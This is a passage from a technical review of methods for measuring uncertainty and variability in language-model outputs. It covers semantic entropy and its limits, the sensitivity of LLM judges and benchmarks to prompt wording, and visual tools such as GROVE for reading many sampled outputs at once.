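Two later studies used newer models. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B on factual questions in English and Chinese. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and datasets, some of which included images.

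| Year | Test | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OPT-30B, trivia | 0.83 | 0.79 (number of classes) |
| 2023 | OPT-30B, questions about a passage | 0.77 | 0.66 (number of classes) |
| 2024 | 30 combinations of models and questions | 0.79 | 0.70 (P(True)) |
| 2025 | Two models, two sets of questions | 0.70–0.77 | 0.75–0.81 (Semantic Energy) |
| 2026 | 18 combinations of models and questions | at most 0.68 | 0.76 (trained comparison of facts) |

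The 0.68 in the last row belongs to the best existing method that Hoche and colleagues tested. The newer scores are lower, but this doesn't prove that spread has become less informative. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers directly compare results from studies that use different rules for which answers are correct. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, accepted any answer that shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. Each study also proposed the method that scored best in its own tests.

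A single AUROC can be imprecise as well. *SENECA* (2026), which presents an entropy estimator for small samples, reports AUROC with a confidence interval. With 400 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods on one dataset is weak evidence that one is better.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of method. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another with the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model seems to have answered only about 4% of the second benchmark's questions correctly. With so few correct answers, the AUROC is imprecise, and semantic entropy would be of little practical use because almost every answer is wrong.

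### The same wrong answer every time

If all ten answers agree, semantic entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't detect errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

These errors are common. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets nearly half of the questions with only one answer class were answered wrongly. From their results, the error rate for such questions appears to range from about 14% for ERNIE on TriviaQA to 44% for Qwen3-8B on the Chinese questions. A system that treated zero entropy as proof of knowledge would pass all of these errors on to users.

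Ma and colleagues propose a repair, Semantic Energy, that uses the raw scores the software converts into probabilities. The conversion discards information, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For two tokens, scores of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 32 and 30. Ma and colleagues argue that higher scores indicate material the model saw more of in training. They average the scores of the chosen tokens over the answers in a class, and treat a lower average as a sign of greater uncertainty.

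On questions whose sampled answers all fall into one class, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every score is tied. Semantic Energy raised this to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is still a weak warning, since a wrong answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a right one in at least a third of pairs. The theory behind the method is also incomplete. The standard training objective depends only on the model's probabilities, so it does not force the size of the raw scores to reflect familiarity, and the method could behave differently in another model. It also needs raw scores, which hosted services seldom provide.

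Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) propose a different fix in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*. They report an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. The basic uncertainty score is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under the cutoff of 0.58, so the system would answer Sydney. An adjustment for how loosely the answers cluster raises the score to 0.62, and the system declines to answer.

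The adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, u/(1 − u), by a factor of at least 1. If all ten answers had been Sydney, u would be 0 and would stay 0 whatever the factor. It therefore helps when nearly all the answers share an error, but not when all of them do.

The example also doesn't fit the paper's formula, which divides each answer between the classes in proportion to its similarity to them. A score of 0.55 would require the embeddings for Sydney and Canberra to point in almost opposite directions. Answers on the same subject usually have very similar embeddings, so the formula would divide each answer almost evenly and give a score close to 1.

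A model's internal state may indicate uncertainty even when its sampled answers agree. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a single mathematics question, on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result while its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. Using such patterns usually requires training a classifier. In the 2024 tests, the trained classifier was less accurate than semantic entropy on average and got worse on types of question it had not been trained on. If a model has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, checking the claim against an outside source is probably the only reliable test.

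### Merging and splitting facts

Semantic entropy can also be wrong because of how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The entailment model put them in separate classes, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

With only ten answers, small grouping errors change the entropy a lot. In the example with classes of 7, 2 and 1, splitting the largest class into 4 and 3 raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28, while merging all three classes lowers it to 0. If the same error affected every question equally, the questions might still rank in the same order. But long answers are probably split more often than short ones, so the score partly measures length.

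Hoche and colleagues found that the usual tools compare facts poorly, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each test. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the two versions contradicted each other, but their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.91. Entailment models gave low scores to answers that agreed. When one correct answer was short and the other was long, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, the average similarity was only 0.29.

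One way to group answers better is to train a model to judge whether two answers to the same question state the same fact. The training data were answers to search-engine questions, sampled from Llama-3.1-8B and marked right or wrong by a judge model. Training pulled the embeddings of two right answers together and pushed those of a right and a wrong answer apart, so no person had to label which answers meant the same thing. Using the trained model to compare answers improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings and raised the best average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76. This is good evidence that poor grouping had been hiding part of the uncertainty signal.

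The training assumes that all right answers to a question state the same fact. This holds for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a request to name a piece by Beethoven, where the Fifth Symphony and the Moonlight Sonata are different answers and both right.

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) keep ordinary embeddings but control the clustering more carefully. They reject any grouping that contains a loose cluster, and choose the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are. Their method is competitive with entailment on four older models, but they tuned two cutoffs for every combination of model and dataset using answers already marked right or wrong. Someone with a new kind of question may have no such answers, and semantic entropy's main attraction was that it didn't need them.

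### Questions with more than one reading

Answers can also disagree because the question is unclear. A model that can correctly name the winner of any specified race may still give several names when asked "Who won the race?" Specifying the race would solve the problem, but more training on race results would not.

Input clarification, a method that Hou and colleagues published in 2024, tries to separate the two causes. A model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the researcher samples answers to each. If z stands for one reading of the question, q_z for the distribution of answers under that reading, and q for the average of these distributions, then

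H(q) = average of H(q_z) + average of KL(q_z ‖ q)

The first part is the average entropy within a reading. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each reading's distribution from the overall distribution, which measures how much the answer depends on the reading.

Suppose the race in the question could equally well be the men's or the women's. For the men's race the model names Adams with probability 0.9 and Brown with 0.1, and for the women's it names Clark with 0.9 and Davis with 0.1. The entropy within each reading is 0.33 nats and the entropy between readings is ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of 1.02. Semantic entropy alone can't distinguish this case from one where the question is clearly about one race and the model gives the same four names with the same overall probabilities. The total would still be 1.02, but all of it would be within the one reading.

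Hou and colleagues interpreted the spread of answers within each reading of a question as the model's lack of knowledge. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, dispute this because some clear questions still have random outcomes. A model asked to flip a fair coin should have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and more knowledge would not lower it.

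They therefore split the total uncertainty into three parts. The first is the variation between readings of the question, which shows how much a clarification would help. The second is the randomness that remains once the question is clear. The third is the lack of knowledge, which they estimate from disagreement between versions of the model with different parameters, or between different models. A single model's answers aren't enough to separate the second from the third.

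Vashurin and colleagues tested whether the part of the entropy between readings could identify unclear questions. On 1,000 questions, each in an intact and a damaged version, it had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, but total entropy without any clarifications was almost as good, at 0.73 to 0.78. The advantage was much clearer on AmbigQA, a set of 1,971 ambiguous and unambiguous questions, where the part between readings scored 0.60 to 0.67 and total entropy did no better than chance.

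Even 0.67 is too low to decide reliably when a chatbot should ask the user what they mean. The method also depends on which clarifications a model generates. If all of them concern athletics and the user meant a horse race, the method will underestimate the part of the spread that comes from differences between readings.

### When post-training removes the spread

Low entropy indicates that a model has learned an answer only if its answers would have varied otherwise. Post-training can remove that variation. Suppose a model hasn't learned the answer to a question and gives three different answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ten draws would almost never all match. If preference training sharpens the distribution as in the typicality argument, with γ = 6.7 (the higher estimate), the first answer's probability rises to 0.97. All ten draws would then match about 71% of the time, even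 though the model has learned nothing more about the question.

The model may still assign this guess a lower probability than a fact it has learned, 0.97 rather than 0.9999, but ten samples are too few to show the difference. Training could also do more damage than this, for example if raters reward confident answers whether or not they are right.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tried to measure how often the spread disappears by sampling ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one class for 40% of the questions when grouped by shared letter pairs, and for 79% when grouped by embeddings. On those questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy is 0.5 by definition. Over the whole benchmark, it was 0.55 with letter pairs and 0.54 with embeddings.

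The letter-pair grouping treats two answers as the same if they share at least 40% of their distinct letter pairs. It easily merges contradictory answers, although Liu calls it the most conservative measure. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" share about 70%. Hoche and colleagues showed that embeddings have the same weakness.

Grouping by entailment put all ten answers in one class on only 6 to 9% of the first 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for grouping by letter pairs. Entailment probably splits too many answers into separate classes, especially long ones, so the true rate is likely between the two. The figures of 40 and 79% therefore depend as much on the grouping method as on the model.

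The collapse rate also depends on the maximum answer length, which Liu normally set at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 8% at 200, although the abstract gives 33.5% for 200 questions at the 200-token limit. Other post-trained models collapsed much less often. With letter pairs, the rate was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3.

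Liu's best evidence that post-training is responsible is a comparison with the base version of Qwen3-14B, for which all ten answers fell into a single class on only 1% of questions. But the base model's answers fell into 9.3 classes on average, which suggests that the grouping separated different wordings as well as different facts. Base models often write in a less uniform style, which may explain part of the gap.

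Collapse also doesn't fully explain why semantic entropy did badly. With entailment, the answers fell into about five classes per question, so there was plenty of spread to measure, yet the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.51. Even on the questions where grouping by letter pairs gave several classes, the AUROC was only 0.57. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for any method based on disagreement, because its questions are chosen to attract errors that a model would repeat. A better test of collapse would compare how well spread identifies errors on ordinary factual questions in the same model before and after post-training.

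As a substitute, Liu uses token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distributions in a single greedy answer. It can vary even when the final answer doesn't, and on the questions with one class it had an AUROC of 0.60. This fits the idea that sharpening keeps uncertainty from showing up in a small sample without removing all of it from the probabilities, but 0.60 is only slightly better than chance. On grade-school mathematics problems, token entropy reached 0.72. Refusing to answer the more uncertain half of these problems raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, but refusing the half with the longest answers raised it to 96.0%.

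### When disagreement is informative

High spread is better evidence about correctness than low spread. If a question has exactly one right answer and the grouping is sound, the share of wrong answers in a sample is at least 1 minus the share of the largest class. If ten answers fall into classes of 7, 2 and 1, at least 30% of them are wrong, and all of them are wrong if the right answer never appeared. This bound holds for any model, however it was trained. A single class gives no such guarantee, because the answers could all be correct or all be wrong.

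Low spread is useful only if the model's answers vary on questions it can't answer correctly. A developer can check this by sampling several answers to each of a set of questions with known answers, similar to those users will ask, and measuring how often the model is wrong when all the samples agree. Agreement is good evidence of a correct answer if that rate is 2%, but very weak evidence if it is 44%, as it may have been for Qwen3-8B on Chinese questions. The check has to use the same sampling settings as the real system, because a lower temperature makes guesses agree more often.

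When a request has many good answers, disagreement among a model's answers isn't a sign of error. A model that names ten different cities when asked for a random one is doing what the user wanted, but the entropy of its answers would be just as high as if it had invented ten different functions for the same protein.

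## Changing the wording of the prompt

People word the same request in many ways. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers sample several answers to each paraphrase of a prompt and check whether answers differ more between paraphrases than between repeats of the same one.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher writes five versions of a yes-or-no question and samples each one 20 times. The shares of "yes" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.7 overall. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, answers with a yes share of p have a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance of all 100 answers is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. This total is exactly the average variance within a wording plus the variance between the wordings' yes shares:

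| Wording | Yes share | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Differences between wordings make up 0.02 of the 0.21, or about 10%. The entropy for ambiguous questions splits the same way, with readings in place of wordings.

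Part of the 0.02 is sampling noise, because five shares based on 20 answers each would differ a little even if the wording had no effect. The five wordings are a sample of the ways of asking the question, so the sum of the squared distances, 0.10, is divided by 4 instead of 5, giving 0.025. The noise in a share based on 20 answers has a variance of about 0.19/19, or 0.01, and subtracting it leaves 0.015. The square root of that is 0.12, so the probability of yes for a given wording typically differs from the average across wordings by about 12 percentage points. This is a rough estimate. Even if all five wordings had the same probability of yes, shares at least this spread out would turn up about 5% of the time.

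One sample per wording isn't enough to separate variation caused by the wording from variation caused by sampling. Each wording's yes share is then 0 or 1, so the variance within each wording is 0 and all the variation seems to come from the wording. Three yeses and two noes from five wordings could come from a model that always gives the same answer to the same wording, or from one that outputs yes 60% of the time regardless of the wording. Sampling each wording a second time helps distinguish these cases, which adding more wordings with one sample each can't do.

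Using several wordings also gives a better estimate of the average answer to the request. With the variances above and 100 samples in total, the standard error of the overall yes share is about 0.13 with one wording, 0.07 with five wordings of 20 samples each, and 0.05 with fifty wordings of two samples each.

### Agreement on repeated prompts

Many studies rely on judge models, so a judge whose verdicts depend on the phrasing of its instructions could distort their results. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. Each item came with two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and each judge received each instruction twice. The effect of rewording is how far agreement between the two wordings falls below agreement between repeats of the same wording.

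| Task | Possible answers | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | yes or no | −0.057 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | −0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | −0.034 |

Seven of the 25 judges came from one developer, and models from the same developer may share weaknesses. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, the loss was clearly greater than 0.02 only for coherence and factual accuracy. They treat 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

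Much of the larger effect on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge's ratings more ways to differ. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 1 to 3 into one category and ratings of 4 and 5 into another, the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most disagreements on the full scale were by only one point.

For yes-or-no answers, the measure has a simple form. If one wording leads to yes with probability a and the other with probability b, then

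agreement on repeats − agreement across wordings = (a − b)²

where the agreement on repeats is averaged over the two wordings. Yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of only 0.01. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, where a judge usually repeats its verdict, so the measure mostly counts how many verdicts flip. A judge whose probability of yes fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would still answer yes both times and look perfectly stable. The study therefore shows how often rewording changes the most likely verdict, but it can miss large changes in the distribution behind it.

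A judge that is inconsistent on identical prompts can also look insensitive to wording. On coherence, one DeepSeek V4 Flash set-up agreed with itself 63.0% of the time on identical prompts and 62.8% across wordings, so rewording seems to have almost no effect. Claude Haiku's agreement fell much further, from 99.8% to 79.2%, but it was still the more consistent judge in both conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded the 11 combinations of judge and task with repeat agreement below 90%. Including them would have lowered the loss of agreement on coherence to 0.158 and changed the losses on the other tasks by at most 0.005.

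The surrounding software can also lower agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty, its agreement on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Agreement across wordings also dropped, to 56%, but the measured effect of rewording, which is the gap between the two rates, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. The effect of rewording is therefore hard to interpret unless the repeat agreement is reported with it.

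### Looking for the features that matter

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took judge prompts from published evaluations, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and ran all five versions on five models at near-zero temperature. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when they ran the same prompt five times. Their text gives 0.24 for the five wordings, but their results by model and task average 0.40.

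Even the higher figure is a large drop, but the baseline matters here too. When Subasic and colleagues repeated a single prompt at temperature 0.7, kappa was only 0.39. Sampling noise at an ordinary temperature can therefore cause about as much disagreement as rewording did at a temperature near zero.

The choice of measure also affects which tasks look unstable. In JudgeSense, agreement fell least on tasks with two possible answers. In Prompt Lottery, two-answer tasks had more identical verdicts than tasks with rating scales but a lower kappa, because kappa discounts chance agreement, which is more common when there are only two answers.

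If certain kinds of phrasing caused the instability, prompt writers could avoid them. Subasic and colleagues coded 50 judge prompts for six features:

- the role given to the judge
- the grammar of the instruction
- the layout of the criteria
- the strictness of the output format
- the amount of context
- the formality of the language

They then shuffled the labels among prompts for the same task to test whether any feature predicted agreement better than chance. Only a stricter output format did, but its effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they held the other features fixed.

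This null result applies only to agreement between different models given the same prompt. The test found no kind of phrasing that reliably made the models agree more, but it did not examine which changes of phrasing make a single model change its verdict. Most comparisons also had only five wordings per type of judge, too few to detect a modest effect.

Subasic and colleagues also found that pairs of prompts with more similar embeddings did not produce more similar verdicts (correlation −0.11). But nearly all their pairs had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, and such a narrow range would hide most relationships.

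Combining the five wordings brought the verdicts closer to human ratings. On one dataset, the correlation with human ratings was 0.54 for the average of the five scores and 0.63 for the score that more than half of the wordings produced. Requiring a majority probably helps partly because it drops items whose scores vary too much for a majority, and these are likely to be the hard ones. Subasic and colleagues did not compare this with asking the same prompt five times, and they note that some of the gain may therefore come from repeated judging rather than varied wording.

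### Benchmark scores and rankings

Concern about wording in benchmarks predates these studies of judges. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that scores a model under many plausible prompt formats and reports the range. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite its finding that formatting alone could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That was the largest gap found, and typical gaps were smaller. The range also cannot shrink as more formats are tried.

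The same caution applies to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). The study used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and gave every version to 34 models. On average, a model chose more than one answer across the six wordings for 15 to 30% of the questions. The number of distinct answers grew with each added paraphrase, which Lunardi and colleagues take as a sign that the paraphrases add variety while keeping the meaning. But that number can never fall as paraphrases are added, and it would also grow if some of them had changed the question.

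They recorded only the most probable option for each wording and did no repeat runs. This avoids sampling noise but hides near-ties. A shift from 51–49 to 49–51 counts as a new answer, while a much larger shift from 99–1 to 51–49 doesn't count as a change.

The average may also understate how often capable models change their answers. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. They probably chose the same option every time, which would make them perfectly consistent. If so, the other 28 models gave more than one answer to about 18 to 36% of the questions.

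Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models did worse and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original wording in training. Older benchmarks showed a weak tendency toward more of these drops, but six benchmarks are too few to establish it. Slight flaws in the paraphrases would also lower scores.

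The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is unsurprising because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87% and they were tested on thousands of questions. Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. Subasic and colleagues used five versions of a judge prompt to rank four models on reading-comprehension answers, and GPT-4o's rank varied from first to third. They used only 100 examples and did not report how much the ranking changed when they repeated the same prompt.

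In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) tested rewordings of a creative request. Ten models described a creature on an alien planet, and three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed from those of typical Earth animals. They collected 30 descriptions per model for the original prompt and 10 per model for each of five rewordings. The correlation between the models' ranks under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. A model's average score typically differed by 1.21 points out of 10 across wordings.

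Sampling noise explains a good part of this. A model's scores for the original prompt had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on average. If the rewordings varied as much, noise alone would make two averages of ten descriptions differ by about 0.6 points on average. The most similar pair was the original, "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail", and "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet". Their scores differed by 0.49 points on average, which is what noise alone would produce with 30 descriptions for the original and ten for the rewording.

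### Wording in the answer options

Benchmark results can also depend on how the answer options are worded. Many multiple-choice tests take the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model that would generate the right answer can then fail because it would phrase that answer differently.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models to isolate the effect of wording. One learned from English text and another from a Spanish translation of it. A third learned from the same text translated into Spanish and back into English, which kept the facts but changed the wording. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two English models with 1 billion parameters scored 72.3% and 70.0%.

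ParaEval generates up to five paraphrases of each option and scores the option by its most probable wording. This reduced the gap between the two English models on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, where models choose the best continuation of a passage, one model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point lead for the other. The remaining gaps between the English and Spanish models were about half a point or less on all four multiple-choice tests.

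Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only the correct answers and kept the most likely wording of each, which raised accuracy on science questions by about 8 to 14 points. This couldn't lower accuracy, since the best of several wordings can't score below the original. The size of the gain shows how much a benchmark's wording can matter, but it doesn't estimate how many questions the models got wrong despite having learned the answer. ParaEval treats the wrong options the same way, and some scores fell as a result.

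Janeiro and colleagues take the maximum to test whether the model has learned a fact in any form. They argue that an average or a sum would test whether it favors the fact in every form. This is true of an average, but a sum gives the probability of the answer class, which a single likely wording can make large. Suppose one option has two wordings with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and another has three with 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. The maximum selects the first option, although the model would give the second answer more often (0.18 compared with 0.12). The maximum also tends to favor short wordings, because every additional token lowers the probability of the text.

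### When a paraphrase changes the question

All of these results depend on the wordings asking for the same thing. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, one template asked whether a response contained errors while the others asked whether it was accurate. "Yes" to the first question meant the opposite of "yes" to the others, so a judge that answered both kinds correctly was counted as inconsistent. Every judge's answers flipped at nearly the same rate, which showed that the template was at fault, not the judges.

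Automatic paraphrasing can cause subtler problems. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase questions and told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". But HellaSwag consists of unfinished passages, and the model being tested has to choose the ending. If a paraphrase finished the passage, none of the options might fit.

Changing a single word can also matter. In AlienBench, the original prompt and the three rewordings that kept the word "creature" each averaged between 4.1 and 4.6 across the ten models. The wording with "a living being that evolved" averaged 5.5, and the one with "an organism" averaged 6.5. "Organism" raised the score of every model. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen had avoided the word "animal" because it would narrow the category, but "organism" widens it to include plants, fungi and microbes, which have no legs or heads. A description that departs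 from the typical animal is therefore a reasonable response to that wording.

People can check whether wordings are equivalent, though their answers are rarely clear-cut. In Prompt Lottery, three annotators rated the extent to which both prompts in each pair required the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues published all their templates but did not have anyone independently confirm that the two prompts in each of their 40 pairs require the same judgment.

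### Fault or reasonable response

Subasic and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting a judge to treat differently worded prompts alike. In formal semantics, two sentences that are true under the same conditions have the same meaning, so a rational judge should treat them alike. In pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, the choice of words can also carry meaning, so a judge might treat them differently. One of their prompts asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and they argue that the extra words suggest a higher standard. In fact, the two descriptions are not true under the same conditions, since a dense legal text can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

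Testing people on the same wordings helps show whether a model's sensitivity to wording is a fault or a reasonable response. In an earlier annotation project that Subasic and colleagues cite, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. In their own study, ten people rated answers under the same prompt variants as the models and reached a kappa of 0.80, twice the models' average. Another measure of the same ratings gave 0.63, so the human baseline is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that wording affects people too, but less than it affects these models.

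If a rewording shifts many models' answers in the same direction, as "organism" did, it has probably changed the meaning of the question, although models trained on similar text could share a quirk. A change in meaning is a less likely explanation when the answers shift in unrelated directions.

Sensitivity to wording can even be useful. Jang and colleagues deliberately varied their prompts to bring the spread of simulated survey answers closer to that of real ones. This sensitivity is much harder to defend when a judge calls a statement "factually correct" but not "accurate". People who write instructions for a judge would seldom see the choice between those terms as a decision, so they would have no reason to test it.

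## Displays of many outputs and what readers can judge from them

People who change a prompt usually judge the result by reading some outputs rather than by calculating entropy. The 13 researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed mostly worked this way. Eight often began with automatic scores, but several said these scores didn't suit their task. The researchers commonly sampled five to ten outputs and read them in a notebook or a text file. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times so that she could see its rare behaviors.

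The researchers had no agreed unit for comparing text, but they often mentioned "the distribution". They cared about what a typical output looked like, how much outputs varied, where they diverged, and which were outliers. Outliers matter a great deal for reliability and safety, but samples of five to ten outputs usually miss them. Reading hundreds of outputs is tiring, so several groups have built displays that show many at once.

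### Lists with highlighting

A plain list keeps every word, but readers have to remember what they read twenty outputs ago. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows the full text of the outputs in a grid, for example with one column for each model or prompt. One view colors passages that several outputs share word for word, and another highlights the five most distinctive words in each output.

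A third view groups sentences that share many words and occur at about the same point in their outputs. In explanations of how a light bulb works, for instance, sentences about the gas that protects the filament get the same color. The interface can also print each group together, one sentence per line, and gray out repeated words. This makes small differences easy to see but removes the sentences from their context. One participant, who was studying arguments about trademarks, found that she needed that context.

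Gero and colleagues asked 24 graduate students to use both this interface and a plain list. When the students chose and edited one of nine emails, neither display had a clear advantage, probably because nine emails are few enough to read in full. The students then looked for differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed more differences with the new interface, and 22 of the 24 found it easier.

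They also spent longer on the task with the new interface (9.7 minutes compared with 8.8), which may explain part of the gain. The grid may explain another part, since several students said it helped to see the two models side by side. The study counted how many differences people wrote down, but did not measure how many would reappear in another 25 answers from each model.

In eight case studies, people brought their own tasks. One person noticed that her prompt had failed once in 50 outputs, which mattered because a failure would break the web application she was planning. She would probably have missed it in a sample of ten. But one failure in 50 is compatible with any failure rate from about 0.05% to 11%, so she could not tell from the display how common the problem was.

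Highlighting works poorly when outputs have too little or too much in common. For one participant's poems and story continuations, the tool found no matching sentences and colored nothing. In other cases it colored so much that the groups were hard to tell apart.

### Graphs of shared phrases

GROVE, the tool that Reif and colleagues built after their interviews, combines all the outputs into one graph. It first splits each output into tokens (whole words by default) and links them into a chain in their original order. It then merges words from different chains if they are the same or similar and occur in similar places. Finally, it draws each output as a continuous path through the merged words. Words that occur in more outputs appear larger.

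For most words, the rule for merging is

score = similarity of the two words − (difference in their positions)/20

and GROVE merges them if the score is above 0.5. Two words with a similarity of 0.7 merge if they are three places apart (0.55) but not if they are five apart (0.45). By this formula, even identical words stay separate if they are ten or more places apart. A name that comes early in some outputs and late in others can therefore appear as two smaller words, which makes it look less common than it is. The user can change the threshold.

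Drawing each output as a whole path prevents a different error. Suppose one output is "Elara studied plants", another is "Finchley studied engines", and the graph merges the two instances of "studied". A reader who saw only the links between words could read "Elara studied engines", although no output contains that sentence.

In their main example, Reif and colleagues asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, with dates, a profession and a greatest contribution. Most of the figures were named Elara, and most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. Readers can see both patterns in GROVE's graph without reading the biographies one by one. Individual outputs are harder to read in a graph, so GROVE also lists them, and selecting one in the list highlights its path in the graph.

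The graph works best for short outputs with similar structures, such as translations of the same poem, whose paths separate and rejoin. Stories about Seattle sampled at temperature 1 produced a graph too tangled to read. More samples can make the graph harder to read because each output adds a path, whereas they make a bar chart more stable. For answers as simple as a random number, Reif and colleagues recommend a count or a bar chart.

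### Testing the graph against a list

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. Each participant used both displays while acting as a game designer who needed descriptions of fantasy monsters and places. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Participants (analyzed) | More accurate display | Faster display | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
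| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more diverse | 47 (36) | Graph, by 12 points (3 to 21) | Graph, by 11 seconds per question (borderline) | Strongly for the graph |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 (26) | List, by 6 points (1.5 to 10) | No clear difference | Split, with strong views on both sides |
| Find specific differences between two prompts, with 20 outputs from each | 40 (40) | List, by 10 points (4 to 16) | No clear difference | Spread across the scale |

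In the diversity task, both sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the correct answer was always the set generated at the higher temperature. This is a rough standard, because a higher temperature may change only the wording. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it kept answering Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, in slightly different phrases. A graph of words makes such variation easy to see, so the study is stronger evidence that people can compare variety of wording than that they can compare variety of meaning.

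In the other two tasks, participants had to answer more detailed questions, such as which name occurred most often or which of two hidden prompts had produced a given sentence. With only 20 outputs per prompt, they could find and count names directly in the list. GROVE's merging may also have made some counts harder to judge, but the studies didn't test this.

The analysis left out the 23% of participants in the first study and 41% in the second who ran out of time before using both displays, so the results mostly describe faster readers. The participants were also not the experts from the interviews, who might have learned to use the graph better.

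In all three studies, participants said the graph was better for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, but in two of them they answered more accurately with the list. Of the comments on combining the two displays, 80% were positive. A combination seems sensible, since people could use the graph to judge variety and the list to check details, but none of the studies tested one.

These studies also don't test whether the displayed outputs are representative of the model. In the second and third studies, Reif and colleagues worked out the correct answers from the same outputs that participants saw, so a perfect score shows that someone read the display correctly, but not that they could predict the next thousand outputs. If 8 of 20 biographies are about someone called Elara, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, and a clearer display wouldn't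 narrow that range.

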